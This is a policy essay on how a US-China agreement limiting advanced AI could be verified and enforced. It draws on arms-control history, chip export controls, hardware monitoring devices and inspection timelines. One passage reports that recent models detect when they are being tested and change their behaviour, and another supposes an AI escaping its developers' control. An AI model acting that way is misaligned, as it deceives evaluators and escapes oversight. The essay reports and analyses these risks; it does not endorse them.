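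China could object to an AI agreement on similar grounds. The United States is ahead, and limits on further development would tend to preserve its lead, although they would also stop the lead from growing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that great powers will sometimes let inspectors in. But by the 1990s neither the United States nor Russia had much use for its chemical weapons, whereas the American and Chinese governments both expect AI to make them richer and militarily stronger.

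The United States and China would therefore each need a reason to comply with an agreement while the other was monitoring them. Together, they would also need a way to make everyone else comply.

### Compliance between Washington and Beijing

American and Soviet negotiators faced the same difficulty from the late 1960s and did not try to create an enforcer. The two governments watched each other with satellites, and later with inspectors, and discussed suspected violations in private commissions. If these talks failed, the injured side could build what the treaty had banned, refuse to sign anything new, or withdraw.

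Pressure from one great power has sometimes made another comply with a treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar was gone. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. The pressure took six years to succeed, and by then the Soviet leader was Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West anyway.

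Enforcement failed under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, and their inspectors visited each other's sites until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia at first denied that the missile existed, then claimed that its range was under 500 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by deploying missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles.

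Five years of talks and some American sanctions did not end the violation. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Just over two weeks later, the United States tested its own ground-launched cruise missile. By then Russia had already deployed its new missile, so it had benefited from the violation, at least for a while. The American response only restored the earlier balance, and Iklé had thought a response of that kind was too weak to deter violations.

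American officials also had reason to leave because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force of the missiles it banned. Each side in a two-party agreement has to worry about countries outside the agreement as well as cheating by the other side.

In February 2023, Russia suspended New START for reasons that had little to do with the treaty itself. President Vladimir Putin cited Western support for Ukraine. The treaty, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and, from February 2018, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The United States responded to the suspension in kind, withholding its own data on missiles and bombers and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would stay within the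 limits on weapons, but without inspections neither could properly check the other's compliance. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

A crisis over Taiwan could end an AI agreement in the same way, even if both sides had kept it.

Neither the INF Treaty nor New START had an enforcer, but the INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles for more than two decades, and New START's limits outlasted its inspections. Each side kept to the treaties for as long as it valued the other's restraint more than its own freedom to build.

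AI may leave less time for this kind of enforcement. Suppose, for illustration, that a violator gains 3 units of benefit a month by secretly training AI in breach of an agreement, until the other side discovers it and responds. The violator then loses 1 unit a month for two years in the renewed race. If the response comes after four months, the violator gains 12 units and loses 24. If it comes after ten months, the violator gains 30 and still loses 24. The violator therefore benefits overall whenever the response takes longer than eight months.

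The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar took six years to resolve, and the INF dispute took five. Both sides could tolerate those delays because each had thousands of nuclear weapons, and one radar or a few dozen missiles could not disarm either of them. If a few months of unrestricted AI development gave one side a lasting advantage, the other might have no useful way to retaliate. People disagree about how large an advantage a few months would bring, and the answer affects the prospects of a US-Chinese agreement as much as the quality of the inspections does.

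In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested a faster response in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one state control over the others, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They expected this threat to deter such projects, and called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It needs no treaty or Council vote, but it requires each side to know how far the other's research has progressed, and a mistake could start a war between two nuclear powers. Inspections would make mistakes less likely, but they would also show saboteurs where to strike.

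### Compliance by everyone else

A joint American and Chinese resolution on AI would have a better chance of passing in the Security Council than one directed at either of them, but France, Russia or the United Kingdom could still veto it. France and the United Kingdom have their own AI companies, and Russia has shielded Iran, North Korea and Syria when doing so served its interests.

The United States and China could use control of the chip supply to bypass the Council. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory used with these chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment and materials. Few countries could build a large modern data centre if these companies refused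 to supply them.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, including some products that foreign companies make with American technology. Like its secondary sanctions on Iran, these controls rely on foreign firms' dependence on the United States. But the United States also needed the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, which introduced their own controls in 2023 after American pressure. An AI agreement would give such governments influence that they lack on the UN Security Council, where none of them has a permanent seat.

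Taiwan would be a particular difficulty, because China claims it and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. The IAEA has dealt with this for decades by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan belongs to neither the UN nor the agency. A similar arrangement might work for chip factories.

Refusing to sell chips would put more pressure on a country that wanted to keep up with the leaders than on one content with the chips it had, because chips already in a data centre keep working for years. Anyone can also copy a published model, and smugglers can move small shipments. The latest American controls are aimed at customers who rent computing power instead of buying chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Commerce Department acted in November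 2026 to restrict Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres.

Enforcement would also probably be selective, because countries that export chips have partners to favour, as the United States favoured India when it won the country a nuclear trade waiver. In 2025 the United States approved large chip sales to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world (Asia Times, 2026). Each power might want to overlook violations by its partners.

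Coe and Vaynman's model suggests how that temptation might be overcome. In the model, each of the two superpowers restrains its own allies because it expects the other to do the same. The United States and China would have some reason to do likewise. Neither would gain if a third country built a system that threatened both of them, and a limit that bound only the two leaders would help other countries catch up.

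The current US chip controls make such a bargain harder. A threat to cut off supplies works only if a country that complies keeps receiving them, but the United States restricts China's access to chips to stay ahead, whatever China does about safety. China has responded by building its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own. Bessent thought that China was "probably many years behind", though as an American official defending the controls, he has reason to say so. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators argue that further restrictions will only speed up self-sufficiency.

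American leverage over China may shrink with time. If China became a second supplier of AI chips, other governments could turn to it when Washington refused to sell. Restrictions on third countries would then depend on Chinese consent, much as the sanctions on North Korea do. China also has some leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that chip equipment makers need. It announced sweeping export limits on them in October 2025 but suspended the limits within weeks as part of a trade truce with the United States.

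### What the two governments agreed in 2026

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. In September officials held the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term, after one under the Biden administration in Geneva in May 2024. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting new restrictions on AI at the time of the September dialogue.

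The meeting in Washington later that month produced the only commitments that both governments have published in matching terms. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which each announce a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The main difference is that the American text uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

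The published texts do not specify how the channel would be used. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

The claims made around the November meeting in Shenzhen go further but have less behind them.

| Date in 2026 | What it covers | Form |
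|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Written statements by both governments |
| 10 November | Sharing methods for testing advanced models before release | American expectation, in a speech by Bessent |
| 19 November | Keeping AI under human control | Xi's position, in China's written account |
| 20 November | Human involvement in any military decision that uses AI | Bessent's spoken account of an agreement |

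Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not report such an agreement. In it, Xi says that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology "always remains under human control", but he does not mention military decisions. The two accounts are compatible, but a government could later deny promising anything that its own account leaves out. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

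An inspector would have nothing to check yet. The September texts set no limit on AI development, and the military promise, if both leaders made it, concerns decisions inside command systems that neither country would readily open to foreigners. The first agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were equally modest. They set up a hotline in 1963 and did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

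Other parts of the relationship could interrupt the talks before then. The new American chip restrictions came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the restrictions to test the improvement in relations. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Is AI too different from uranium?

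Some critics think the nuclear comparison misleads more than it helps. The amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changes from year to year, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that any fixed threshold would soon become outdated, and suggest having experts revise it regularly. Belfield accepts that the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

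Unlike plutonium, AI models can also react to an inspection. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Rost argues that even full access to a model and its training records does not solve this problem. Two honest inspectors might therefore examine the same system and disagree about whether it broke the rules.

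These differences matter more for detecting and judging violations than for what governments do afterwards. Inspectors need different methods for sarin, anthrax and enriched uranium, but Russia could block penalties over all three because any permanent member can veto action by the Security Council. The same would probably be true of violations involving computer chips.

Under the definition of accountability that Rost uses, someone must be able to observe what the accused has done, and a competent body must be able to demand an explanation and impose consequences. Observation is harder for AI than for nuclear material. But the nuclear regime's worst failures over North Korea and Iran were in imposing consequences, after inspectors had reported what they knew.

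The critics are right that technical doubt would also weaken enforcement. To defend friendly governments, Russia and China have had to dispute physical evidence such as particle samples and bomb craters, or raise procedural objections. With AI, a great power protecting another state could point out that the experts disagreed, and some governments would vote with it in good faith.

An agreement on AI could be easier to enforce than one on nuclear weapons in one respect, because an AI system that escaped its developers' control could first harm the country that built it, whereas a secret nuclear arsenal mainly endangers other countries. Two governments that believed this would have a reason to keep their agreement even when nobody was checking. But the danger would not deter a government that expected superintelligence to be safe and profitable, which is why the 2025 draft treaty keeps air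 strikes as a last resort.

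## Which design choices would make an AI verification body less dependent on great powers?

An AI verification body would depend less on the great powers if it could inspect, report and stay in existence without needing a new decision from them each time. Russia could end the first investigation into chemical attacks in Syria because the investigation's mandate needed renewing, but it could not end the work of the OPCW team that took over, whose mandate has no end date. Even so, no treaty clause can make the United States or China accept a penalty.

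### Publish the finding before the vote

When the IAEA describes a state's conduct as "non-compliance," it also starts the case on its way to the Security Council, which gave Mohamed ElBaradei a reason to avoid the word in 2003. In Syria, the OPCW's investigators publish their findings first and governments decide afterwards how to respond, so the reports were useful even while the Security Council was deadlocked.

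An AI body could set a deadline for publishing inspection findings, so that its director could not hold back a report while states were negotiating. Staff might have 30 days after an inspection to publish one of three conclusions: that the evidence fits the state's declaration, that it does not, or that they were unable to check. If a state shut inspectors out, the body would automatically publish the third. The IAEA Board can already act on a similar standard when inspectors cannot rule out diversion of nuclear material. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

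Publication is harder for AI than for sarin because inspectors would need to test a company's secret code and model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copied them would have the model. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests on sealed equipment that both sides have examined and that would release very little information, in the strictest case only a yes or a no.

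A test that returned only a "no" would protect the company but persuade few people, because they could not see the evidence behind it. Governments that doubted the findings on Syria could read the evidence for them. The United States and China would have to agree in advance how much a test may reveal, and then let the equipment into their data centres.

### Make the consequence the default

Snapback restored UN sanctions on Iran without a new resolution. But Resolution 2231 did not assign anyone to decide whether a notification was valid, and governments disputed the notifications made in 2020 and 2025. An AI agreement should list the states that may trigger a penalty and specify whether a state that has stopped complying keeps that right. It should also name an official who must accept or reject a notification within a few days.

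The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same idea to inspections. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Baker and colleagues note that no challenge inspection has ever taken place. The rule still depends on a government being willing to accuse another, so an AI body's own staff should also be able to request an inspection.

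*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China and would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Either government could therefore refuse an inspection of its own data centres. Letting inspections go ahead unless both governments objected would remove this individual veto, while still allowing them to stop a frivolous request together.

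The chips themselves could also apply a default. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes tamper-resistant devices that would sit alongside AI chips and check what the chips do. In one version, the devices enforce a set of rules that expires after, for example, three months. A group of major governments would all have to sign any new rules, and the chips would stop working without a valid set.

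If extending the existing rules required every government's signature, any one government could threaten to lock everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority of the group extend them. New rules would still need every signature, so the government least worried about the risks would decide how strict those rules could be.

### Mandates that last and votes without a veto

A permanent mandate would have saved the panel of experts on North Korea, but it would not guarantee an AI verification body access. The IAEA's mandate in Iran never lapsed, yet inspectors have not entered the bombed enrichment plants since June 2025. The United States and China would have to keep admitting inspectors year after year, and an AI treaty could at most ensure that any refusal became public quickly.

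Fixed limits on AI would also become less effective over time. The 2025 draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a run just under the limit would achieve what had once taken nine times as much computing. The limit would have to come down, but under the draft either the United States or China could block the change. If the limit instead fell on a published schedule unless members voted to hold it, a government that wanted looser rules would have to win that vote.

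Two-thirds majority voting let the OPCW bypass Russia's veto over Syria, but it does not always weaken great powers. The United States used the same rule to dismiss José Bustani, the OPCW's director-general, in 2002.

Large states can also gain a veto through weighted voting. If members hold 100 votes in total and a decision needs 67, a state with 34 votes can block it alone. If the United States and China each insisted on 34, all other countries would share the remaining 32. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for such a veto, because a hostile majority could otherwise write rules against chips or models that mainly one country uses.

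Fear of a hostile majority is reasonable when a body is changing its rules, but less so when it is opening an investigation or approving a budget, because the majority could do less harm. The body could decide investigations and budgets by majority vote and require American and Chinese consent for changes to the rules.

### Money and appointments

By November 2026, late American payments had left the OPCW preparing to pause its operations. To reduce this risk, members of an AI body could pay a full year's costs into a reserve before it started work, and lose their votes after a few months of arrears instead of two years. The reserve would be cheap compared with the industry the body helped to monitor. The OPCW's whole yearly budget of €83 million would buy about 3,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use.

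A levy on chip sales could replace national contributions. Baker and colleagues put the price of 4 million AI chips, roughly what Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, at $120 billion. A 0.4 per cent levy would raise $480 million, about as much as the IAEA's regular budget. But the body would still depend on the United States, because Washington could order Nvidia to stop paying. A reserve covering about a year's spending would not end that dependence, but it would give the body time to find other money.

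Bustani won his case against dismissal too late to get his job back, so a treaty could keep a director in post until a tribunal has ruled on the dismissal. A single long term would also remove the need for reappointment, which gave the United States a chance to oppose ElBaradei.

The United States and China would still insist on a say in the director's appointment. The draft treaty lets them alone choose the director and gives them control of the budget. Even so, a director whom both had chosen but neither could easily remove would have more freedom than one who needed their support for reappointment four years later.

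### Penalties in small steps

The Iran nuclear deal's snapback mechanism could only restore all the earlier UN sanctions at once, so it was poorly suited to small violations. The yearly reports and visits that followed the missed American and Russian deadlines for destroying chemical weapons worked better, in that both countries finished destroying their declared stockpiles.

Baker and colleagues set out a similar series of steps for cases where the evidence is ambiguous:

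1. The inspectors ask the state to explain.
2. They concentrate on the suspicious site, for example by testing more chips or interviewing more staff.
3. They use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, up to reading the code themselves.
4. They demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computing while they investigate.
5. Other governments impose part of a penalty, so that a state cannot build up a large violation from many doubtful ones.

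The first two steps would need no vote if the treaty gave staff the authority in advance.

A later step against most countries could be to cut off their access to shared computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the necessary chips. If the United States and China offered computing time to states that complied, they could withdraw it from any that stopped complying.

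They could also withdraw it the same day, which they can't do with chips already delivered. Smuggling weakens a chip embargo further. Gomes describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for the large-scale training that Baker and colleagues want inspectors to monitor.

The United States and China would have little to fear from such penalties. Each would instead fear the other's freedom to exceed the limits in response, which could also be granted in steps. If inspectors could not account for some of the computing in one country, the other could use an equal amount outside the limits until the first explained the gap. This response would be proportionate and need no vote, but each matching step would also bring both countries closer to the danger they signed the treaty to avoid.

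### What could inspectors show, and how fast?

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Governments would declare their large computing clusters and the work done on them. Inspectors would then check that the declared work took place and obeyed the rules, that the known clusters did nothing else, and that no clusters were hidden. A violator would try to exploit the weakest of these checks.

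They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks.

| Layer | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | Some exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | Needs development; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
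| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether the chips did more work than the state declared | Unsolved technical problems and larger margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees are willing to report | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Already exists |

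The last three depend largely on how hard it is to keep many people quiet. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that a secret project will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, separate verification measures that could begin at once from those that need years of research. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. With small changes to existing equipment, they could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but slow links to other chips. The group could still run models that answer users' questions, but it could not usefully join a large training run, and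 inspectors would not have to see any code.

Most of the other mechanisms need years of development. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test, in under two years, one version of the devices that Aarne and Petrie describe, and then fit it to existing chips. Meters built into new chips would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years to reach wide use, or five and a half to eight years in all. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

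Once the equipment worked, the speed of detection would depend mostly on funding. Baker and colleagues estimate that detecting violations ten times faster costs roughly ten times as much, because inspectors check ten times as often. If inspectors checked monthly and the first check after a violation caught it, the violation would go unnoticed for two weeks on average and a month at most.

Small violations are more likely to go undetected. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, examiners take apart one device in every thousand, chosen at random. If somebody has tampered with 1,000 devices, the examiners have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If somebody has tampered with 100, the chance is about 10 per cent.

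Baker and colleagues see little point in cutting detection time by a few hours if governments then need days to ask for clarification and deliberate. Those steps took years in Iran's case.

### Iran's 52 months

The first UN sanctions on Iran came in December 2006, 52 months after its hidden nuclear sites became public and 15 months after the IAEA Board found it in non-compliance. Faster detection could not have shortened the last 42 of those 52 months, because ElBaradei had already sent the Board his first written report by June 2003.

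An AI violation could be over much sooner. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, puts the longest economically worthwhile training run at 8.6 months, as a central estimate, with a range of 6 to 14. Beyond that length, a developer would get more for its money by starting later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects leading developers' training runs to reach that length around 2027.

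At Iran's pace, a violator could complete six such runs in a row between exposure and the first sanctions. Counting only from the finding, it could finish one run and most of a second. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the amount of new AI computing capacity sold worldwide was doubling every nine months in October 2026. At that rate, it would grow about fiftyfold in the 52 months between exposure and sanctions, and any penalty would then concern an obsolete model.

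The final training run is also only the last stage of developing a model. Companies first use computing power for experiments, for generating training data and for models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Inspectors who looked only for large final runs would start late, but the earlier work also gives them more chances to notice that a model is being developed.

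Suppose a state begins a nine-month training run that breaches a treaty, and the treaty sets a deadline for every step.

| Step | Days allowed | Days since the run began |
|---|---|---|
| A monthly check finds a discrepancy | 30 | 30 |
| The state explains itself | 14 | 44 |
| Staff investigate and publish a finding | 30 | 74 |
| Notice period before the penalty applies | 30 | 104 |

The penalty comes after about three and a half months, with more than five months of the run left. If it also needed a vote at a quarterly meeting and members postponed that vote twice, it would come six months later, after the run had finished. The IAEA Board put off its latest report on Iran at five meetings. In this example, switching from monthly to daily checks would save at most 29 days, while each postponement adds about 90. Deadlines and default penalties would therefore save more time than better sensors.

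Iran suspended much of its enrichment work during its talks with the Europeans, so the delay was not entirely wasted. Diplomatic delays do less harm if the suspect activity stops in the meantime. An AI treaty could require such a pause as soon as a focused investigation began. The United States and China would then have to leave very expensive equipment idle because of a suspicion. They might accept that for a single named cluster and a fixed number of weeks, but probably not for a whole country's AI industry.

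### Letting each side see a breach in time

If the United States or China violated an AI agreement, the main response would come from the other, so each would need to detect violations early. Mutual inspections helped the INF Treaty work, but they had ended 13 years before the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Inspectors might have missed the new missile anyway if they had kept going only to the sites they used to visit, but an AI agreement should still keep inspections going for as long as its limits last.

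Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In the first, devices block chips from doing forbidden work, so neither side can suddenly abandon the rules. But if one side secretly learned to defeat the devices, it could race ahead while its rival's chips stayed restricted. In the second, the devices only report what the chips are doing. Nothing physically prevents a violation, but the other side can respond as soon as it sees one. Aarne and Petrie think the second kind is likely to be more stable.

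They support this with a simple model of a race between two states. Suppose, for illustration, that the existing balance of power is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it is worth nothing. A state that breaks the agreement first and has a 75 per cent chance of winning can expect 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, which is slightly more than the 1 it gets by keeping the agreement. If the race also carries a risk of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, cheating becomes the worse choice once that risk passes 11 per cent. Aarne and Petrie likewise find that a risk of around 10 per cent could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

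If early warning lets the other side respond quickly and cut the violator's chance of winning to 60 per cent, cheating is worth only 0.9, which makes it worse than complying even without any risk of catastrophe. This result depends heavily on how much the government wants to win. If winning is worth 3 instead of 1.5, a 60 per cent chance is worth 1.8, and only a risk of catastrophe above 44 per cent would deter it. Inspection can therefore hold a cautious rival to an agreement, but not one that believes it can safely dominate the world with AI.

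The United States and China could inspect each other directly or leave inspections to an international staff. Baker and colleagues expect states to trust an international staff more readily not to steal secrets, but it would take longer to organise and would lack a major power's intelligence capabilities. Other countries could rely on the two powers to monitor each other, but they would need an international staff with its own access to learn whether the two had agreed to overlook each other's violations.

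### Would great powers join a body they could not block?

The United States and China might refuse to join a body designed to depend less on them, just as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes letting either country overrule the technical staff, because no agreement could work without both countries.

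Great powers have joined bodies whose decisions they cannot block. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to the OPCW, and Russia stayed even after losing the 2018 vote on Syria and later its seat on the Executive Council. Great powers have been much less willing to accept automatic penalties against themselves. The snapback of UN sanctions that Russia and China agreed to in 2015 applied only to Iran.

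On that evidence, these are the design choices that the United States and China might accept:

| Design choice | For themselves | For other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Findings published by staff | Probably, if the tests protect secrets and the accused can reply | Yes |
| Penalties that apply unless a vote stops them | Only if the penalty is the other side's freedom to match the violation | Yes, for chips and shared computing |
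| Permanent mandate | Probably, with a right to withdraw | Yes |
| Majority voting | For investigations and budgets | Yes, where they expect to win |
| Reserve fund and protected director | Probably, if both approve the director | The same arrangement |
| Graduated penalties | Questions and focused investigations; a short pause is doubtful | Yes |
| Mutual inspection | Yes, because neither would trust an agreement without it | Inspection by the body's staff instead |

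The first column may be too optimistic. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect commercial secrets, and AI companies have more valuable secrets than most. Tests that reveal only their result might therefore do more to persuade the two governments to join than any concession on voting, but such tests still need years of work.

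Both governments would also insist on a right to leave the treaty. The NPT requires three months' notice, which is a third of the length of the longest worthwhile training run. An AI treaty could require longer notice and keep inspectors in the data centres until the notice period ended, so that if a government expelled them early, its rival would be warned.
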